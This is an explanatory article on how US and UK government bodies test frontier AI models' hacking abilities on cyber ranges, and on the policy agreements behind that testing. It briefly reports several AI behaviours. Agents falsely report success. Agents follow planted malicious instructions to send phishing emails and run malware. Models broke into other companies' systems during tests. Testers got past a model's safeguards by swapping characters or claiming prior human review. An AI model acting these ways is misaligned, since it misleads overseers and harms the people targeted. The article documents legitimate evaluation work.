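# Government cyber ranges and national laboratories as test sites for frontier AI models

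## What is a cyber range, and why test an AI model on a government one?

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or simulated computers on which people practise or test attacks without harming working systems. Students train on ranges, companies rehearse their response to a break-in, and armed forces try out their tools. Governments now also use ranges to test how far the most capable AI models can get into a network without human help. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and the United Kingdom.

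Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition is loose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, defines them only as "particularly capable general-purpose AI", and the models that qualify change with every major release. A model by itself can only produce output, such as text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line, that let it carry out a task over many steps.

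Breaking into an organisation also takes many steps. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a typical route in *AgentCyberRange*. The intruder looks over everything the organisation exposes to the internet and finds a forgotten debugging page on a web server. The page runs any command it is sent, so the intruder now controls one machine, called a foothold. From there the intruder gains administrator rights, gets past the antivirus software and moves from machine to machine until they control the whole cluster. An attack that runs from a first foothold to the final goal is called an end-to-end intrusion.

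A cyber range has to contain enough of an organisation for an attack route to exist. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet for teachers and employers from the US standards agency NIST, describes a range as a copy of an organisation's local network, tools and applications, joined to a simulated internet with its own web pages, email and traffic. Some of the equipment may be real and the rest virtual. The target network is the part that a tested model tries to break into.

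The military used cyber ranges long before anyone tested AI models on them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the US National Cyber Range early in this century because commanders had no neutral way to learn whether cyber weapons and defences worked. Its designers planned fewer than 1,000 nodes because they valued close measurement over size, and they modelled it on the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, where units fight mock battles under observation. Its successor, the National Cyber Range Complex, has sites from Florida to Hawaii, and its staff build copies of military networks with anywhere from a handful of machines to thousands. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier use of a range to test automated attackers, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs scanned and patched computers and competed head to head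 on a network cut off from the outside world.

### An invented range trial

In a range trial, an AI agent repeatedly attempts to complete an attack on a range. The trial below is invented, but its method comes from published trials, mainly those of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

Engineers at a government institute build the network of an imaginary parcel company, with fourteen machines in three segments. The first segment holds desktops and a file server. The second holds an internal wiki and a server where the company's programmers build software. The third holds the customer database, which only the build server can reach. The engineers leave several machines without a useful weakness, because a real intruder does not know in advance which ones are worth attacking.

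The agent starts with a clerk's login on one desktop, so it does not have to break in from the internet. UK AISI's trials also skip that step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the institute's ranges as small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. Results also depend heavily on what else the agent is told at the start. Liu and colleagues gave agents either a bare entry address or extra help, up to a map of the network and its known flaws. The best system they tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside the network when given the least information and 46.3 per cent when given more concrete hints.

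The agent gets a command line, the programming language Python and some standard scanning programs. A simple program runs each command the model writes and returns the result. When the record of the attempt grows too long for the model to take in at once, the program replaces the older part with a summary. The developer has switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because the institute wants to measure the most the model can do. UK AISI calls switching off the filters common practice in frontier testing. It has also permitted internet access as a standard part of its cyber tests, so a range described as "isolated" may still be connected to the internet.

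The goal is to copy the customer table out of the database. The institute allows 100 million tokens (fragments of words that the model reads or writes) per run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same cap, and five runs per model, for a UK AISI range with a 32-step attack. The researchers told the model whether it had finished the task but gave it no feedback on partial progress.

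The parcel company's engineers have divided the attack into twelve steps, and they score each run by how many the agent completes.

| Run | Steps completed | Where the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | The agent searched the file server but missed a password stored there |
| 2 | 7 | It took over the wiki and could not get into the build server |
| 3 | 7 | It stopped at the same point as in run 2 |
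| 4 | 9 | It controlled the build server when its tokens ran out |
| 5 | 12 | It copied the customer table |

Between runs, the engineers restore every machine to its original state. Otherwise, a password file that the agent created in run 2 might still be there in run 3. They also check the result against the machines' records, because an agent can report that it succeeded when it did not. Liu and colleagues automated both jobs in the software that runs their range.

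In the trial, the agent completed an average of 7.8 of 12 steps and finished the intrusion in one of five attempts. The average is useful for comparing models because it shows progress long before any model reaches the end. The completion rate is closer to what a defender wants to know, but five runs are too few to measure it well. At the 95 per cent confidence level, one success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.5 and 72 per cent. More runs would narrow that range but would require more tokens and more time with the model.

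### What the range adds to a capture-the-flag task

Capture-the-flag tasks are an older and cheaper test than cyber ranges. Each is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string. McFadyen and colleagues drew on a UK AISI set of 71 tasks in areas such as cryptography and website exploitation. These tasks are easy to mark, and a tester can run dozens in parallel.

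Separate puzzles have two weaknesses as tests. First, they are becoming too easy. By May 2026 two models had success rates near 100 per cent on the longest tasks in the narrow set that UK AISI uses to track progress, even under a tight token limit. Second, a score on separate puzzles does not show how well an agent would do on a chain of them. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of the parcel company's twelve steps nine times in ten, and the steps are independent. If any failure ended the run, the agent would finish 0.9¹², or 28 per cent, of its runs. If it could recognise each failure and make one fresh attempt, each step would succeed 99 per cent of the time and the agent would finish 0.99¹², or 89 per cent. Its puzzle scores would be the same either way. Only a range trial can distinguish the two cases, because it requires the agent to recover from its own mistakes, remember a password it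 found hours earlier and decide which machine to try next.

In trials on Liu and colleagues' range, agents missed hidden entry points, did well in one run and poorly in the next, and stopped partway through long attack chains. They also fell for honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to catch intruders.

A low score on either test may still reflect how the test was run more than the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets raised scores substantially on both the puzzles and the range, and that newer models gained the most. A trial with a small token budget therefore gives a lower bound on a model's ability.

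A high score can overstate a model's ability, because most ranges so far have been easy targets. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AISI reports that its ranges had no active defenders (people or systems that watch the network and respond during an attack) and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI drew no conclusion about well-defended systems. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to measure the effect of a defender by putting a second AI agent on the network. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, their attacker captured every flag when unopposed and none against the most effective defence. On a more elaborate copy of a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed and reduced the number of machines it took by 45 per cent. Some of these researchers work for a company that sells cyber ranges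 and others for a security firm, so they have an interest in the case for harder ranges. Their defender was also software, and a human security team might do better or worse. Still, the results vary enough that a score from an undefended network cannot substitute for one from a defended network.

Neither kind of test can measure how likely anyone is to use a model for a crime. They also can't measure how well the filters on the public version would stop someone who tried, because the testers had the filters switched off.

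### Ranges, testbeds and supercomputers

Announcements about governments and AI testing often use "testbed" for facilities that have no target network. The US Department of Energy (DOE) applies the word to computing systems at seven of its national laboratories, some as small as a single processor, which researchers mostly use to try out new chips and software. Staff also use them for red-teaming, the search for a model's weaknesses and dangerous abilities. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from five senators, defines a testbed more broadly as any facility or mechanism equipped for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing of a technology's function, performance and security. The senators wanted standards for qualities such as reliability, privacy and a system's tendency to leak data. A laboratory could meet the bill's definition with or without a cyber range.

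At some testbeds, the model is the target of the attack. *DOE, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory partner on AI testbed*, an article in the trade publication SC Media, describes the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which runs hostile tests on models that users upload so that electricity companies and their suppliers can learn how secure those models are. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Tennessee lab's own centre for similar work. A grid operator needs this kind of test before installing an AI system, but the test does not show whether the system could break into the operator's network.

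A national laboratory may run a frontier model on its supercomputer to do research rather than to test the model. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which had previously helped OpenAI assess models, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. The laboratory was using o3 for research, including work on how plutonium ages.

A facility can serve more than one purpose, but it works as a cyber range for an AI model only when the model is attacking a network. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes software that uses a supercomputer to run many attacks on AI models at once. The models are the targets there, so the supercomputer is not working as a cyber range for them. The supercomputer is called Frontier, but the name has nothing to do with frontier models.

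### What each body could bring

AI institutes supply the testing method and the staff. UK AISI was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which lists cyber ranges among the institute's open-ended tests for agents. Its American counterpart is part of NIST. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

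Intelligence agencies see real intrusions, including ones that never become public, and could use that knowledge to judge whether a target network resembles anything worth attacking. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models pass the threshold for special handling. Defence departments already have ranges and people whose job is to build and attack them. The national laboratories have large computers cleared for secret data.

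Part of the appeal of a government range is its secrecy. If the layout of a target network is public, a model may have seen the solution in training or may look it up during the test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found agents retrieving published write-ups during their trials. However, outsiders cannot check a secret result. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai instead published their range, which has 156 machines in eight internal networks, for anyone to run. There is disagreement over whether a university or company can build a range as realistic as a government's.

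The developer supplies the model and so controls much of the trial. It decides which version the testers receive, how early they receive it, and which filters are removed. The choice of version matters because results can differ between snapshots of the same model. UK AISI got better results from a later snapshot of Anthropic's Mythos Preview than from the first one it tested. Without an agreement with a developer, a government can test only publicly available models, however good its range is.

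## What have AI developers agreed with the US testing centre at NIST?

The American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let the testing centre at NIST examine their models before release. NIST has announced the agreements in short notices but has not published the texts, so outsiders do not know some of the terms that matter most for a range trial, such as how early the testers get a model or whether they ever hold a copy of it.

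### Two rounds of agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, each with a memorandum of understanding, on 29 August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on how to measure models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in collaboration with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

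Much of the expertise needed to judge whether a model could help with a nuclear weapon or an attack on a power grid sits in other agencies. In November 2024 the institute set up a group to bring it in, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with the institute in the chair. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names the founding members:

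- the DOE and ten national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River
- the Department of Defense, including its chief AI office and the NSA
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The members agreed to share expertise and technical infrastructure, develop new tests, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects they cover include cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The Defense Department already had cyber ranges, but the announcement did not list any range among the infrastructure that members would share.

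On his first day in office, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In a notice from that month, NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and kept it inside NIST. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was less concerned and expected the core mission to continue under a new name. The centre did continue to evaluate models,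 although many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The second round of agreements came on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agency had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. It does not explain what changed.

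The Commerce Department took its announcement down within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the old address led to an error page on 11 May and later redirected to the centre's website. The department gave no explanation. The testing seems to have continued, since two people familiar with the centre said in July that its work on frontier models was ongoing, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer.

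The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST had probably adopted it by 30 September 2026, when staff last edited the agency's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, assigns the classified measurement of cyber abilities to other agencies.

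### What the terms allow

The table compares what NIST has made public about each round.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, plus new versions of the earlier agreements |
| Time of access | Before and after public release | Before and after public release |
| Safeguards | Nothing public | Developers frequently supply models with fewer safeguards or none |
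| Participants | The institute, with the UK institute helping on feedback | Evaluators from across government may join, and give feedback through TRAINS |
| Classified testing | Nothing public | The agreements support it |
| Legal force | Non-binding memoranda | Voluntary, but the legal form is not public |

"Fewer safeguards or none" covers a wide range of cases, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more exact about what the centre tested. It compared a Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The centre ran the American models without their system-level safeguards, which include the separate filters that screen requests and answers. It left in place the model-level safeguards, which are the habits of refusal that a developer trains into the model itself, so the American models could still turn down a task. A refusal early in an attack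 on a range can end the whole run, so these remaining safeguards could lower a range score much more than a score on a set of separate puzzles, where each refusal loses only one puzzle.

In the same study, the centre downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran the models on cloud servers it controlled. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run a model. The centre used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through an API, which lets a customer's program send prompts to a model running elsewhere, so it did not need their weights for this study. NIST has not disclosed whether any agreement entitles the centre to them.

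This matters for a cyber range because an agent has to read passwords, files and network maps to carry out an attack, and with an API all of that text leaves the range for the computers where the model runs. That would be acceptable if the target network belonged to a fictional company, but a problem if it were a copy of a military network. Testing a model on such a copy would require either putting the model's weights on government machines or using a cloud service cleared for secret data. NIST promised that the agreements would support testing in classified environments, but did not specify which of these options the developers had accepted. Putting the weights on government machines is feasible, since Los Alamos already had OpenAI's o3 running on a classified network in 2025, though for research.

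NIST's notices also give no minimum period of access. They do not commit a developer to submit every model or the final release version. The 2024 notice covers "major new models" without defining the term.

It is also unclear who decides whether results become public. A company might have the right to review or block a report, and the government can delay one. A former State Department official recalled in Just Security that the centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were then held up for months because Commerce Department leaders could not make up their minds. An agreement with the developer cannot have caused that delay, because the model's weights were publicly available.

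If a developer withheld a model or released one against the centre's advice, the centre would have little recourse. The 2024 memoranda were not binding, and any remedies in the later texts are secret. According to Transformer, neither the companies nor anyone in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Developers still have technical and commercial reasons to cooperate. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the centre's testers found they could get past Anthropic's safeguards by swapping characters or by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and that Anthropic fixed the flaws. It also points to a commercial motive, which is that companies that take part help to define what counts as safe AI.

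In addition to these agreements, the White House drew up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models under the June 2026 executive order and finalised it in August. It had still not released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework replaces the centre's agreements with developers, adds duties to them or leaves them unchanged.

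### What the centre has tested

By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had not released. The public has seen few of the results. NIST's list of the centre's announcements includes a pre-release test done jointly with the UK institute when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, but the later reports on particular models are about Chinese ones. This is partly because the AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. American models appear in the reports for comparison.

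NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, was the first of the centre's evaluations of Chinese models. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The centre also tested whether AI agents would follow malicious instructions planted in their path. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to do so as agents built on American frontier models, and some sent phishing emails and ran malware. This test took place in a simulated environment, but it was not a range trial because the agent was the victim of the attack.

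Later evaluations measured hacking more directly, mostly with separate tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, included a cyber component. The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, used a selection of hard tasks from CTF-Archive, its own collection of 285 capture-the-flag tasks. NIST reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of them and DeepSeek's model about 32 per cent.

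The GLM-5.2 assessment of July 2026 added ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, a model received a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and had to build the most powerful attack it could. Each flaw carries up to 16 flags, the first for reaching the faulty code or crashing the program and the last for making it run any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview captured 57.2 per cent of the flags, GPT-5.5 40.7 per cent and GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent. Of the two American models, GPT-5.5 scored higher on the capture-the-flag tasks, with 70.5 per cent to Mythos Preview's 65.6 per cent. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, unlike the one on ExploitBench. A model's lead in one kind of hacking task evidently does not carry over fully to another.

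To track cyber ability over time, CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. On the centre's charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise that model's chance to about 91 per cent. The method lets the centre compare models that have not all taken the same tests. However, it treats each task as a separate event, so it does not measure the memory and recovery that a range trial tests. The July chart used four cyber benchmarks, none of which is a range: ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, and the older Cybench and CVE-Bench.

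The centre did use a range later that month, in a joint project with UK AISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes trials on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI also uses in its separate trials. The reports up to that point do not describe a range belonging to the American centre or a trial of an unreleased American model on any range, but the centre's unpublished evaluations may have involved either.

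System cards, which developers often publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks, offer some indirect evidence about CAISI's unpublished work. In the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none to CAISI. CAISI may have found less, but it may also have reported its findings privately, and developers choose what to include in a system card.

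### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the new executive order into effect. The centre was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its story.

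The newspaper attributed this to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The security argument has some force, because criminals could use a detailed account of how a model broke into a network to learn which model to try and what to ask it. The argument is weaker for summary scores, and weaker still for models whose weights anyone can download.

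Some officials objected that the centre was already doing the work the order gave to a new group. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, raised a different objection in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Senator Budd's office (2026) released the letter on 26 June. Budd accepted that powerful models were a security matter and that the NSA should have a role. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

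The halt was partial. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July, one week after the model's release. The centre later reported on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. It has also kept publishing guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from October, advises developers on handling agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. In November the centre asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

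All three model evaluations on NIST's list since June are about Chinese models. Perhaps the instruction never covered them, or perhaps the White House relaxed it after the complaints; no official has explained. Despite the halt, the July assessment of GLM-5.2 includes scores for an American model, Mythos Preview, which was one of the models whose abilities had prompted the concern. There is still no public report on any American model that the centre tested before release under the 2026 agreements.

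### Who runs the centre

The centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, took the post in April and lost it after four days. White House officials had objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

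Raman was still filling in four months later. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported on 8 November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had no permanent leader and that the administration had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials told her about the new reporting line anonymously. She also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is an overstatement because it has published reports and guidance since June.

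Other reporting supports the account of a move towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information, says that in October the administration was planning to transfer three senior officials from the centre, who would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run it when he told it to stop publishing.

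A White House official said the centre was transferred because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and that its leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. Events earlier in the year partly support this. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, the centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

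Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that officials close to the president might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such decisions. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but most evaluations are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone had.

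The centre is also small for its task. Congress gives it $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer estimates the centre's 2026 funding at closer to $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year government loan. By its estimate, UK AISI has almost six times that funding and more than three times the staff. Outside partners supply some of what the centre cannot build alone. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions from the company Scale AI, the first test produced under a research agreement signed in February 2025.

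No statute sets out the centre's duties, so a commerce secretary can rename or redirect it. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House science committee worked on the text in late June 2026 and also called for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department. The DOE is one candidate because it already has national security resources and supercomputing agreements with AI companies.

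## What part do the NSA and the defence department play?

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the US defence department that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. Since June 2026 its director has also been responsible for deciding which AI models are so capable at hacking that the government should see them before release. The tests behind that decision are classified. No public source shows that they include trials on a cyber range, or that any defence department range has hosted such a trial of a frontier model.

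### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden first gave the NSA a role in testing AI models in his October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. Under the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute at NIST would work with developers and lead unclassified tests, while other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' capacity to detect, generate or worsen cyber threats. The tests were meant to measure how much a misused model could speed up an attack.

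Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and the institute would tell the developer about any serious danger. The NSA would in effect have been a specialist adviser to a civilian body.

Biden's memorandum gave the NSA little detail on how to test models, and its instructions to the agency did not mention a range. It was more specific for the DOE, which was to test for nuclear risks and had to set up automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers and a secure way to move companies' models into its facilities. The NSA's deadline fell in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, and it is not publicly known whether the agency met it. Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026.

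In May, the *Washington Post* reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Two people told Axios about a separate plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of the AI that federal, state and local governments use (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Trump's executive order left that plan out but settled the question of cyber tests largely in the NSA's favour.

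### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had rejected an earlier version hours before he was due to sign it, saying that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the earlier version. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release.

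Under Section 3 of the order, which covers frontier models, the Treasury, the defence department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) have 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities. They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). NIST's testing centre therefore has a say in the process but does not run it.

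A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its cyber abilities pass a certain threshold. The order tells the departments to determine the threshold, then adds that the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and others. Accounts of the director's role differ. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes the director as deciding which models pass. The letter that Senator Budd's office released describes the agencies as setting the threshold together and the director as deciding who may see the assessments. Read literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold. But the order names nobody else to judge individual models, so the director presumably determines the threshold and also decides which models pass it.

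A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. The order does not name an office to apply to, set a time limit for the answer or provide for an appeal.

If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. If a developer planned to release a new model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public some weeks later, the government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest, because the order counts back from the release to the banks. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer just one week. People disagree about whether even 30 days is long enough for a range trial.

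In return, the order provides for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure to protect the developer. These could include limits on which officials handle the model and what they do with it, but the order gives no details. It also does not specify whether the developer hands over the model's weights or only lets officials send prompts to it. Its closing section rules out any right a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or other laws.

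The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. Another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered models.

The last clause of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not change officials' powers under other laws.

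### Joint testing under NSPM-11

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed three days after the order, replaced Biden's memorandum. It is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly, but three of its provisions concern testing.

One tells the defence department, the DOE, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies through the AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft, including malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. They "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff and running joint red-team exercises. In these exercises the red team would probably attack the company's model or its computers, whereas in a range trial the model does the attacking.

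Another provision gave the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security. The White House would review the methods before any were published.

Under the memorandum's most relevant provision, White House officials were to draw up a roadmap for secure computing centres by early September. The roadmap should include "an AI test range for national security use cases", if money is available. The memorandum does not define a test range. "Use cases" suggests a place to try out systems that agencies want to adopt, such as software that analyses satellite images. The range might contain a target network, but the text does not require one. There is no public sign that the range has a site or a budget.

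Under NSPM-11, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation arrangements. A company that had lost its military contracts could therefore still have its models tested. This might matter for Anthropic, which the Pentagon has designated a supply-chain risk because the company would not relax its limits on some military uses.

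### The framework since August

The White House met its deadline. On 3 August, an official said that the tests were final but gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results, Reuters reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Talks on the next steps had begun, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

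One term did become public. In early August the White House told major developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the same day, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called for the whole world to adopt American open models. The NSA can still download an open-weight model after release, but by then it is too late to recall the model if a test goes badly. The programme therefore excludes from early testing the models for which an early warning would be most useful.

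It is also unclear which developers are taking part. Anthropic was invited to a White House meeting about the tests on 4 August, and OpenAI and Google reportedly were too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had visited the week before to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models. Attending a meeting does not commit a company to taking part, and public reporting has not named any developer that has handed over a model under the finished framework.

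"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event on 27 August. He mentioned many conversations with frontier developers but did not name them or disclose whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing it against classified networks. Only some of these would allow a trial on a secret range.

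The White House kept the framework secret even after Protect Democracy sued for its release in early September. The group feared that secrecy could hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Cairncross's office later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. If sharing is barred, the United Kingdom's testers could lose early access to American models.

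### How voluntary is it?

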